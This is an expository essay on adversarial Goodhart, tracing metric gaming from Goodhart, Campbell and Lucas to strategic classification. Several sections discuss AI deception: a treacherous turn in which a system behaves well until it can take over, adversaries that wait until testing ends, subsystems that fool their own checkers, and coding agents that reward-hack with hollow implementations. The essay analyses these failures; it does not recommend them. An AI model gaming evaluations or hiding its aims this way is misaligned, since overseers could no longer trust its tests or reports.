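# Adversarial Goodhart: how agents exploit a published metric

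## Three early warnings about published metrics: Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to lose its value as a guide once someone uses it to control what it measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 in a paper on monetary policy, and writers on education, medicine, policing and artificial intelligence have since adopted it. In adversarial Goodhart, the measure fails because someone with different aims responds to it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes this from three other forms, in which a measure can fail without anyone trying to exploit it.

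A school experiment in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, shows how this happens. Around 1970, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the children the answers to items on the final test. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, which they had delivered. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell retold the story in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He concluded that achievement tests may well be good indicators while teachers aim at general competence, but that once the scores become the goal of the teaching, they become a poor measure of what the children have learned, and the teaching gets worse.

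The schools' goal was for the children to know more. Nobody could observe that directly, so the test score served as the metric, or proxy. The evaluator is whoever sets a metric and acts on it, here the school authorities. The agents are those who gain or lose by the score and can influence it, here the contractors. An agent can raise a score in two ways. Improvement raises it by advancing the goal, as when a contractor teaches a child arithmetic. Gaming raises it without a matching gain in the goal, as when a contractor drills the answers. The recorded score doesn't distinguish the two, but a held-out test, made of items the contractors had never seen, would have done so.

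It mattered both that the contractors' stakes were high, because their income depended on the score, and that they knew the items in advance. Disclosure is how much of a metric, rule or test the agents can see before they act, and in Texarkana it was nearly complete. Gaming ability, meaning how easily an agent can raise its score without improvement, was also high, since a child can memorise an answer faster than learn a subject. If the contractors had known only that there would be an arithmetic test, they could still have coached test technique, but they could not have handed out answers. We can't tell from this case how much of the damage came from the money and how much from knowing the items in advance.

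### Money in Britain

Goodhart's own case involved no cheating. Around 1970, he and other economists at the Bank of England were looking for a stable link between the amount of money people hold and the state of the economy. Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money*, reviewed the published estimates of that link and added their own. A colleague, L. D. D. Price, concluded in 1972 that equations of this kind were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". If the demand for money follows income, prices and interest rates in a known way, a central bank can work out how a change in interest rates will affect the money stock.

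In its simplest form the equation has two parts. The money people want to hold, $M^*$, depends on real income $Y$, the price level $P$ and an interest rate $r$:

$$\ln M^*_t = a_0 + a_1 \ln Y_t + \ln P_t + a_3 \ln(1+r_t)$$

Actual holdings $M$ then close a fixed share of the gap each quarter:

$$\ln M_t - \ln M_{t-1} = (1-\gamma)(\ln M^*_t - \ln M_{t-1})$$

For M3, the broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the estimate of $\gamma$ was about 0.64, so holders closed roughly 36% of any gap each quarter.

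The Bank soon checked its equations. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted them to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The M3 forecast was too low in nine of the ten, and in eight of those nine the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty. For companies' holdings of M3, the error exceeded 11% in one quarter of 1973. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, did better, with only two significant errors. The historian Duncan Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, calls the Bank's equations "spectacularly wrong in 1972" and argues that the error contributed to the monetary explosion of those years.

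The banking system had changed. In September 1971 the authorities dropped the ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks gave up their agreement on interest rates. Banks began to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which pay a market rate of interest. Companies now had a reason to hold more interest-bearing money at any given level of income and prices. Hacche accepted that the equations might have been wrong from the start, but thought structural change was the more likely explanation. When he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, the behaviour of M3 became easier to explain.

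Goodhart drew on this experience in his paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. The paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the attempt to run the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". His law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "some limited empirical observation".

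In the same account Goodhart recalls that by 1975 the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. The dates suggest that targeting did not cause the breakdown in Britain, at least. The British M3 equation had failed by 1972, but according to *The 1981 Budget*, the Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced an M3 target only in July 1976, the year after the Sydney paper. *The long road to 1981* describes the British authorities as very reluctant to take monetary targets seriously in the decade after 1968. Even West Germany, which went first, began publishing its target only in late 1974. When the British equation failed, nobody was trying to hit or fake a published M3 figure; the banks were openly doing what the new rules encouraged. Selection could also explain the pattern Goodhart noticed, since central banks picked the aggregate with the best past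 fit, and an aggregate picked for its unusually good record will tend to do worse afterwards.

So the original case behind Goodhart's law is weak evidence about published metrics, though it does show that a relation can hold for eight years and then break down within a few quarters after the rules around it change.

### Crime figures, nails and body counts

Campbell was writing about how governments find out whether their social programmes work. He gave a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Sydney, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that his formulation arguably came first. He stated two "pessimistic laws". The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that the more they use it this way, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes"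 it is meant to monitor.

His police example shows both. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Campbell drew on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who had found that officers left complaints unrecorded or recorded them only after solving the crime. This is hard to catch because there is no independent record of complaints. Worse, Skolnick found that burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, and the more they confessed to, the lighter the sentence. These confessions raised the clearance rate, but Skolnick believed that many were false, which would mean the courts were rewarding burglars for confessing to crimes they had not committed.

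The two laws do not always apply to the same cases. Soviet planners who judged factories by the weight of their output got the heaviest products, such as the largest nails. Planners who counted items got the smallest nails, and those who went by monetary value got factories that made a single product to avoid stopping to retool. In each case the metric accurately measured the factory's output, and an audit would have confirmed it. Similarly, when an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff could raise their numbers without lying, by concentrating on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglecting those who most needed help. The opposite happens when police leave complaints unrecorded, which makes the number false but may leave ordinary policing much as before. An audit of the records can catch the false number, but to detect the problem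 with the nails, the planners would have had to check whether the nails were needed.

Making a metric more reliable therefore doesn't protect it from corruption by itself. In Vietnam the American military introduced the "body count" because earlier estimates of enemy casualties were inflated and impossible to check. The new measure counted only bodies left on the battlefield, but once officers began to rate battalions by it, having bodies to count became a military goal in its own right. Campbell traced even the massacre of civilians at My Lai to this pressure, a large claim that he asserted more than he demonstrated.

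Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". The closest he came to a controlled comparison was between vote counts and the census in Chicago. Vote counting had elaborate precautions and the census had few, yet people suspected the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently. This supports the first law only loosely, since public trust is a poor measure of accuracy and the comparison holds little constant besides the city.

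Campbell's own text also offers a counterexample, the American cost-of-living index. He names it among the indicators already used to make decisions, but a few pages later lists it among those that "seem relatively immune to distortion". He recommended that researchers study how such institutions work, but did not say what protected them. A plausible reason is that few of the people who would gain from a higher index can do much to move it. If so, how much a metric is used matters less than whether people have both a high stake in it and a strong ability to game it, as the police did.

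### Inflation and unemployment

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas reached a related conclusion that did not depend on corruption. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* he addressed the large statistical models that governments used to choose economic policy. These models describe how people have behaved, such as how much they saved, when they invested and what wages they accepted. But people base these decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a change in policy leads them to decide differently and will "systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

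His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the pattern in which years of high inflation had also been years of low unemployment. It looked like a menu, on which a government could buy more jobs at the price of somewhat faster inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued that the bargain would not last, because workers would come to expect the inflation. Glasner (2013), in *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, reproduces the passage in which Lucas turned their argument into a small model. Sellers in many separate markets offer the same good. In market $i$, output in period $t$ departs from its normal level (in logarithms) by

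$$y^c_{it} = \beta\,(p_{it} - E p_{it})$$

where $p_{it}$ is the local price and $E p_{it}$ is what sellers there believe the general price level to be. A seller who sees his price go up, and takes it for a rise in his own price relative to others, produces more. If he knows that all prices have gone up together, he has no reason to.

In a simplified version, everyone expects prices to rise at the usual rate $\pi$. Total output then differs from normal by $\beta(\Delta p - \pi)$, where $\Delta p$ is actual inflation. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the usual inflation rate is 2%, output is 1% above normal in a year when inflation happens to reach 4%. An economist who plots output against inflation over enough such years will find a reliable upward-sloping line and may advise the government to hold inflation at 4% permanently. But once people expect 4%, the gain is $0.5 \times (4 - 4) = 0$. The economist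 estimated $\beta$ correctly, and it has not changed, but the line has shifted because its position depends on the inflation people expect.

Glasner objects that Lucas's assumptions rule out every source of trouble except mistaken beliefs about the general price level, and that such a narrow example cannot establish a general truth. This is a fair objection to the claim that inflation can never permanently raise employment, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that a well-estimated relation can shift when someone exploits it. The 1970s seemed to support Lucas. In 1978, he and Thomas Sargent called the predictions that expansionary policy would bring low unemployment "wildly incorrect". Keynesian economists answered that the decade's combination of inflation and unemployment had other causes. Because an oil shock hit in the middle of the decade, economists cannot identify a single cause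 from the record.

Disclosure matters more directly to this argument than to the other two. Estrella and Fuhrer, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, specify that people's forecasts should change when they can observe a change in policy. A government that kept its new inflation policy secret would get the extra output for a while, but probably not for long, since people who experience 4% inflation year after year will come to expect it even without an announcement. Publication here mainly affects how fast the relation shifts.

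### From three claims to one slogan

No one is evaluating Lucas's workers and firms. They pursue their own ends under new rules, without trying to mislead anyone, and an economist's forecast fails as a result. Goodhart's banks look much more like them than like the Texarkana contractors, and Goodhart himself says in *Goodhart's law* that his law encapsulates the core of the Lucas critique. Unlike Lucas, he adds that authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may take part in the gaming themselves, by adjusting their own conduct or ignoring manipulation they notice.

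The agents in Campbell's cases know that others judge them by a number, which gives them a motive to pursue the number itself. Some falsify it, while others, like the nail factories, reach it honestly with output that serves no purpose. Deceit is common in these cases but not necessary, and the harm extends beyond the statistic to the schooling, policing or production it is meant to measure. Of the three accounts, Campbell's is the closest to adversarial Goodhart as later writers use the term.

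Most people know none of these statements in the original, but they do know the sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Reference works often attribute it to Goodhart, but the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997, as *Goodhart’s law* acknowledges. Her version is easier to remember, but it omits the monetary setting and the idea of a relation between two quantities that held under one set of rules and failed under another. It also drops Goodhart's hedge. He wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse, while she wrote that a measure "ceases" to be good. Taken literally, her sentence implies that neither the cost-of-living index nor the clearance rate is a good measure.

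The broad reading has nonetheless proved attractive because so many institutions fit it. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, pairs goals with proxies across whole sectors, such as sound research with publication counts and patients' health with hospital profits. He also adds a scale, which the slogan lacks. He treats goal and proxy as two directions and measures the proxy's worth by the cosine of the angle between them. At 1, an agent that cares only about the score still does everything the evaluator wants. At 0, its efforts don't help the goal, and below 0 they harm it. Many real metrics presumably lie between 0 and 1, where agents that chase the score still do the public some good.

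Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas did not separate the effect of publication from other changes. Goodhart wrote about pressure, Campbell about use and Lucas about policy, and in their examples agents usually learned of the metric just as their pay, careers or profits began to depend on it, or as the rules around them changed. Agents can also infer an unpublished rule, as people do when they notice rising prices. Testing the effect of disclosure therefore requires changing what agents know while their stakes stay the same, then checking the goal by some means other than the metric. Such tests should establish when publication turns a good metric into a bad one, and how much worse it becomes.

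## How gaming by other agents differs from other proxy failures

A metric can fail even when nobody is gaming it, so understanding how publication affects a metric requires separating the failures agents cause from the rest. The usual vocabulary for this comes from Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a post on the forum LessWrong. Garrabrant, who works on AI alignment theory, sorted proxy failures into four types and illustrated them with basketball.

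Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Height helps in basketball but is an imperfect guide to skill, so a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is only 6 feet 3 inches tall. Extremal Goodhart appears when scores fall outside the range where anyone has observed the relation between the metric and the goal, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the metric but the goal does not improve, as when a person who notices that good basketball players are tall takes up the sport in order to grow.

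Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent other than the evaluator. For example, players who hope to turn professional may lie about their height. The evaluator and the agent want different things but depend on the same limited resources, so their goals tend to conflict. An agent that knows the metric has a reason to make the options that serve its own goals score highest. If it does so, the highest-scoring options no longer serve the evaluator.

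The agent's knowledge of the metric matters more in adversarial Goodhart than in the other three types. A coach who keeps his preference for height secret will still be misled by noise and by extreme cases such as Wadlow, who needed leg braces, but applicants won't know to lie about their height. Garrabrant therefore suggests secrecy as a partial defence, though he doubts it would work against a superintelligent AI. He also points out that an adversary can exploit the extremes, because few options have very high scores and it is easier to tamper with those few than with the whole range. For example, if a scout looks only at the ten tallest applicants, ten liars are enough to fool him.

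Garrabrant calls adversarial Goodhart the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. That is hard to reconcile with the British money supply figures, which nobody was trying to hit or fake.

### With and without a reward

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial type according to whether the evaluator has given the agent a reason to care about the score. In adversarial misalignment, the evaluator has given it no such reason. The agent has its own aims, knows that the evaluator will later choose by the metric, and makes its own selections with that in mind.

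*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives an example from electricity grids. Some grids set prices and output with a program whose criteria are known to the producers. An owner of power lines or plants can shift prices in its own favour by timing maintenance strategically, and the energy company Enron did this legally. Enron profited from the program's predictable response, not from a reward for its score. Manheim says this kind of manipulation is possible because the manipulator can plan around a known rule.

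The 2018 paper uses the name "Campbell's law" for one form of misalignment, in which the agent chooses its own metric after seeing the evaluator's. The name fits Campbell's examples badly. The schools in Texarkana paid their contractors based on the score, so the contractors belong with the incentive cases, or "cobra effects". That name comes from a story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, leaving more of them than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the story only supposedly historical.

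In these cases the evaluator changes what the agent wants. If the agent's original goal was $G_{A_0}$ and the evaluator's metric is $M_R$, the reward gives the agent a new goal:

$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$$

In a normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that the evaluator had ignored because it was constant or invisible. Presumably nobody farmed cobras before the reward, so a dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among existing cases, without creating a new cause. Campbell's employment-office staff, who concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place, would be an example. An inspector who could find a cobra farm would find only a different mix of clients at the employment office.

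### A toy model of a hijacked choice

For the case named after Campbell, Manheim and Garrabrant offer a two-line model. Imagine a large number of possible states of the world, from which the evaluator will keep those that score above a threshold. The evaluator's metric $M_R$ is its goal $G_R$ plus some other quantity $X$. The agent's metric $M_A$ is its own goal $G_A$ times the same $X$:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

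The model is easiest to follow with numbers. Let $G_R$, $G_A$ and $X$ be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between the agent's goal and its metric is then

$$\text{corr}(G_A, M_A) = \frac{E[X]}{\sqrt{E[X^2]}}$$

Over all states this is 0, because the average of $X$ is 0. The product $G_A \cdot X$ is high when both factors are strongly positive and equally high when both are strongly negative, so we can't tell from a high $M_A$ whether the agent does well.

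Now the evaluator keeps only the states where $M_R$ is at least 2, about 8% of the total. A state usually needs a high $X$ to be kept, so in the kept states $E[X]$ is about 1.32 and $E[X^2]$ about 2.32, which makes the correlation about 0.87. This selection removes nearly all the states in which $X$ was negative, and a high product now almost always means a high $G_A$.

The agent can exploit this by acting before the evaluator does. Suppose it can rule out every state in which $M_A$ is below 1, which removes about 90% of them. The average of $G_A$ among the remaining states is still 0, so checking it at this point would not reveal that the agent has favoured itself. But once the evaluator applies its threshold, that average rises to about 1.25, compared with 0 without the agent's interference. The average of $G_R$, which the evaluator cares about, falls from 1.32 to about 1.01. The average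 score rises slightly, from 2.64 to 2.75, so the evaluator's records show a small improvement.

The trick depends on the agent knowing how $X$ enters the metric. If the evaluator had used $G_R - X$, the surviving states would have had a low $X$, and the same interference would have left the agent with an average of $-1.25$. An agent that had to guess whether the metric added or subtracted $X$ would gain nothing on average.

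The paper specifies only that $X$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and wrongly claims that the correlation over all states is zero. The correlation is $\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$, which is zero only if $\mu$ is, and is 0.71 when $\mu = \sigma = 1$. Manheim repeats the claim in 2019. The argument still holds after the correction, but with a positive mean the agent's selection would favour its own goal from the start, and so would be easier to notice.

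The model also doesn't explain why an agent would act so indirectly. An agent that could discard any 90% of states would do better to keep those with the highest $G_A$, which would give it an average of about 1.7 without harming the evaluator. So the model shows that an agent can use someone else's selection to benefit itself, but not that this is its best strategy. The indirect approach would make most sense for an agent that cannot favour itself openly.

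### Adversaries inside the system

In Garrabrant's two AI examples, the adversary is inside the thing the evaluator is selecting, whereas Enron was outside the program it exploited. In a treacherous turn, an AI system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to take over. Its developers want a system that will always do what people want, but their metric is whether it does so in training, when it has no power to do otherwise. A system with different aims has every reason to pass, and more tests of the same kind will not expose it.

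The other example is a predictor that considers many hypotheses and gives the most weight to those with the best record. Garrabrant has in mind the "universal prior", an idealised predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer could run. The goal is to predict well for ever, but the record covers only the past. A hypothesis could predict well until the predictor relies on it, then make predictions that steer the predictor's behaviour. Before the switch, it will get as much weight as a hypothesis that keeps predicting well.

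Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some candidates that use adversarial strategies, even if nobody put them there on purpose. They see a related danger in any system made of parts. Suppose one part forms beliefs about the world and another uses those beliefs to judge its own performance. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may raise its apparent performance by fooling the first. The designer's difficulty is getting a part to do a task rather than convince the rest of the system that it is doing it. Demski and Garrabrant concede that treating the parts as separate agents with their own goals is "not particularly realistic", but they think the underlying conflict is hard to avoid.

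They also suggest that the four types tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and finally adversarial. Adversarial failures come last because adversaries will not want to start manipulating until testing is over, and those that a search produces do not exist until the search is powerful enough. If so, a clean test record is weak evidence of safety. But the order is a conjecture that has been argued for, not measured, and it seems to apply mainly to adversaries that the system generates itself. Human agents are there from the beginning, and the Texarkana contractors did not need much optimising power to hand out answers.

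The one defence Garrabrant offers besides secrecy is to choose a metric so simple, and pursue it so hard, that an adversary has no room to add anything. A search for a plan to reach Mars that scores well on a complicated metric might return a plan to build a superintelligence that gets there and also kills everyone. If the metric were simply speed of arrival, that plan might lose to one that went straight to building the rocket. He stresses that this is not a good defence, but it is all he has. The fastest rocket might accelerate too hard for anyone to survive, in which case the defence against adversarial Goodhart would cause extremal Goodhart.

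### Many agents at once

In a draft called *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim complained that the 2018 paper had focused "far too much" on a single agent facing a regulator. His 2019 paper describes five ways interacting agents can go wrong. It defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent's behaviour harms its own results because of what other agents do, whether or not malice is involved.

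Accidental steering occurs when several agents, without malice, together push a system past the point where their metrics stop working, in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. One of Manheim's examples is overfishing. Suppose a fish population collapses if the total catch exceeds 100 tonnes a year, and three fleets each take 40. None of them could cause the collapse alone, and each sees only its own waters and healthy catch. Something similar happened on Amazon, where two pricing programs that reacted to each other raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

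In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. For example, scientists may all benefit from one another's research and still spend so much effort competing for grants that the research suffers. The remaining three failures can involve a deliberate opponent. Adversarial optimisation means exploiting the situations that the victim's model handles worst. Manheim puts the toy model in this category. Input spoofing and filtering means feeding the victim false evidence or hiding true evidence, such as by posting fake reviews or discouraging unhappy customers from writing real ones. In goal co-option, the opponent gets into the system the victim runs on and changes its scoring rules, data or output.

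Accidental steering matters for disclosure because it can be mistaken for gaming. When an evaluator publishes a metric, many honest agents may start working on the same thing at once, and their combined effort can push the system out of the range where the metric was reliable. A metric's failure after publication therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone gamed it.

### Is it a separate kind of failure?

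Critics have complained that the adversarial category is too broad, since it includes power companies, treacherous AI systems and basketball players who lie about their height. It is also defined differently from the others. Regressional and extremal Goodhart describe statistical relations between metric and goal, and causal Goodhart describes what happens when someone intervenes on them, whereas adversarial Goodhart describes who caused the problem. This makes it hard to prove that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case.

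Adversarial Goodhart overlaps with the other proxy failures. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent can produce its effects through any of the other mechanisms. In their example, a teacher alters test scores. The same act is causal Goodhart if the teacher is the evaluator, and adversarial Goodhart if the teacher is an agent whom someone else evaluates.

The scheme's categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses them to sort failures of AI coding agents. It classes tests that run through lines of code without checking the logic as extremal, and tests that pass without the work that normally makes tests a sign of good code as causal, but these may well be the same tests. It also classes as extremal 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations, code that satisfied the checker without doing the job. Anyone who regards the coding agent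 as having goals of its own could just as well call those runs adversarial.

It therefore seems better to use "adversarial" to mean that an agent with different goals broke the link between metric and goal, and to use the other types to describe how the link broke. A failure can then be both extremal and adversarial.

The second question deserves its own label because the remedies differ. *Embedded Agency* describes a method, taken from earlier work, for avoiding extremal failures. The evaluator picks at random from the top fraction $f$ of a pool it trusts, instead of taking the option with the highest score. If the average error across the pool is at most $c$, the expected overestimate is at most $c/f$. With $c = 0.1$ and $f = 10\%$, that is at most 1. But agents who learn of the rule can fill the pool with options that merely look good. The average error can then exceed $c$, and the guarantee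 no longer holds. Manheim similarly concludes that methods of this kind can help against accidental over-optimisation but are not an effective defence against agents who exploit the evaluator.

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law often leaves out agents too. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that much can depend on the statistical relation between the goal and the metric's error, but it considers only settings without malicious or adversarial players. An evaluator can estimate that relation from past data if it stays the same, but an agent who knows the metric can change the relation after the estimate is made.

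### Whether gaming needs intent

Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial misalignment as something an agent does knowingly, but their broader definition of adversarial Goodhart requires only that an agent with different goals cause the collapse. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, another LessWrong post, argues that hostile intent is unnecessary and gives the example of a manager who takes agreement as a sign of good reasoning. He notices that people agree with him more when he has more authority, so he seeks more authority, sincerely believing that he is becoming a better communicator. The story is plausible, but it is an awkward example because the manager is deceiving himself and has no separate evaluator to exploit. The post's author was also unsure how to classify the effect of power, and moved it from adversarial to causal to regressional and back again.

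John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that rewarding agents by an imperfect proxy, or merely selecting them by it, creates a pressure that tends to make the proxy worse. They apply this argument to economics, but also to neuroscience and ecology, where it would be strange to describe agents as scheming.

The process requires little intent, as an invented version of the Texarkana schools shows. Suppose 10% of contractors drill students on likely test items out of habit and always reach the required score, while the rest teach properly and reach it half the time. The schools renew the contracts of those who succeed, and newcomers copy the methods of those renewed. The share of drillers rises to 18% after one round, 31% after two and 78% after five. By then most high scores come from contractors who drill, although nobody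 has cheated or even thought about the metric.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) states the general point more strongly, reading the earlier literature as showing that the gap between metric and goal is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. That is a fair claim about whether a weakness exists, but how soon anyone exploits it still depends on the agents, because selection can only spread a trick that some agent already uses. If no contractor had happened to drill, the schools could have kept renewing contracts by score for years without harm.

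Secrecy would not have protected these schools, because the contractors in the example never needed to know how the schools chose. Announcing the rule and the likely items in advance would have made the decline faster, because the other 90% could have switched to drilling in the first year.

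## Mathematical models of agents who know the scoring rule

Publishing a rule lets agents exploit it, but it also makes their response easier to predict. An evaluator that knows what agents want, and how much money or effort each change to their record would take, can choose a rule that still works after they have reacted. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the version that most later work builds on. It starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who found out could easily buy "an attic full of unread books".

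The model is a game in two moves. The evaluator first commits to a rule $f$ and publishes it. Each agent then sees the rule and may change its features from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. If $f(y)$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and acceptance is worth 1 to the agent, the agent chooses

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \,[f(y) - c(x,y)]$$

An agent that the rule already accepts changes nothing. A rejected agent makes the lowest-cost change that would get it accepted, provided the cost is less than 1. The evaluator wants its decisions to match the truth about the agents' original features, so in this model every change is gaming, like the unread books that get the child into the school without making the child a better pupil.

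### A cut-off that everyone can see

Suppose a college wants to admit qualified applicants. Applicants' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.5 or above are qualified. The college sees only a score, which equals quality unless the applicant games it. Any applicant can raise their score by up to 0.2, but raising it further would cost more than a place is worth.

If the college publishes a cut-off of 0.5, everyone with a quality between 0.3 and 0.5 games just enough to get in. The college then admits 70% of applicants, though only 50% are qualified. If it publishes a cut-off of 0.7 instead, only applicants with a quality of at least 0.5 can reach it, so the college admits exactly the qualified half. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which moving the published cut-off from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy.

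So gaming does not necessarily ruin a published metric, even when everyone does it. The college can subtract the 0.2 because it knows that everyone near the cut-off will add it.

Real records have many features, and Hardt and colleagues show that the same method can still work if costs are "separable". This means that each set of features has its own cost, and an agent who changes from one set to another bears only the difference, or nothing if the new set has a lower cost. Agents will then always move to the lowest-cost set that the rule accepts. The evaluator loses nothing by accepting every other set that costs at least as much, so it only has to find one cut-off on the cost scale. Their algorithm takes a sample of people whose features and true quality the evaluator knows, works out who would find it worthwhile to reach each possible cut-off, and picks the cut-off with the fewest errors.

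*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that separable costs make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction, and calls the assumption "somewhat unrealistic". A family with many books and a child with poor marks could, in effect, exchange the books for better marks. But Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, even if the evaluator knows everyone's true quality. This means that no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large population, though a particular college might still find a good rule easily. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also treats the global optimum as intractable, and considers local optima.

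Hardt and colleagues tested their method on records of review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They report that it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But the researchers built the model of the spammers' costs themselves, so the test shows that the method tolerates some errors in that model but doesn't show that real spammers respond as the model predicts.

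### Who pays for the accuracy

At a cut-off of 0.7, the college makes no mistakes, but the 40% of qualified applicants whose quality is between 0.5 and 0.7 have to game the score to get in. An applicant with a quality of 0.6 who refuses to game is rejected.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this harm by the social burden, the average cost to qualified people of gaining acceptance. In the college example, suppose each 0.01 added to a score by gaming costs 5% of the value of a place. The social burden is then zero at a cut-off of 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.7, the cost is half the value of a place for an applicant with a quality of 0.6, and nearly all of it for one just above 0.5. The average over all qualified applicants, including those who don't need to game the score, is 20% of the value of a place.

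A cut-off of 0.6 is a compromise that removes half of the errors. The college still wrongly admits the 10% of people between 0.4 and 0.5, and the social burden on qualified people is 5% of the value of a place. Removing the remaining errors would raise the burden by another 15% of that value. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, an evaluator can only become more accurate than with the ordinary cut-off by increasing the social burden. They suggest that an aid organisation, for example, may prefer an intermediate cut-off, because people in need may find it very hard to change their features, but those who game the rule use up scarce resources.

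The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose one group of applicants pays twice as much as everyone else for the same increase in score. Its members can afford to raise their scores by only 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.7 shuts out those with a quality between 0.5 and 0.6, a fifth of the group's qualified applicants. Milli and colleagues show that if two groups have the same distribution of quality but different costs of raising a score, the gap in burden never shrinks as the evaluator raises its cut-off.

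They illustrate a related problem with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a lender that raises its cut-off to guard against gaming increases the burden on those Black borrowers more. The difference in scores comes from the data, but they assumed the cost of raising a score and did not measure how much gaming took place.

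### Refitting the rule to gamed data

To choose 0.7, the college has to know that applicants can add 0.2. Otherwise, it might keep checking its records and updating the cut-off, as many organisations do with predictive models. Suppose it starts at 0.5, records scores to two decimal places, and later learns which applicants were qualified.

In the first year, the college sees a large group scoring exactly 0.50, nearly all of them unqualified, while everyone above that score is qualified. It therefore raises the cut-off to 0.51. The next year the group reappears at 0.51, still mostly unqualified, and the college raises the cut-off again. As the cut-off rises, the weakest applicants can no longer reach it, and more qualified applicants have to game to reach it. At 0.60, the group contains people with qualities from 0.40 to 0.60, about half of them qualified. Rejecting them all would no longer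 reduce the errors in that year's data, so the college stops after ten updates. It still wrongly admits 10% of the population.

The college makes a mistake by treating each year's scores as fixed. It can tell from its records that raising the cut-off to 0.70 would reject many qualified people if nobody reacted. It can't tell from them that those people would game their scores up to 0.70 and that unqualified people would be unable to.

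Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of this. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. If $\theta$ is the evaluator's model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the data that people generate once the evaluator uses it, then the evaluator's real error is

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on a single case $Z$. The model appears twice, because it both makes the predictions and affects the data. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises this quantity. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it has itself produced. The cut-off of 0.6 is stable but not optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, since the evaluator hears nothing that would challenge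 its choice.

In the college example, every cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 is stable if the college keeps its rule when no change would reduce its errors. The best cut-off is therefore stable, but the college can't reach it from 0.5 by refitting. In general, though, the best rule need not be stable, as *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) emphasises. Milli and colleagues see an advantage in the lower stable cut-offs, because these burden qualified people less.

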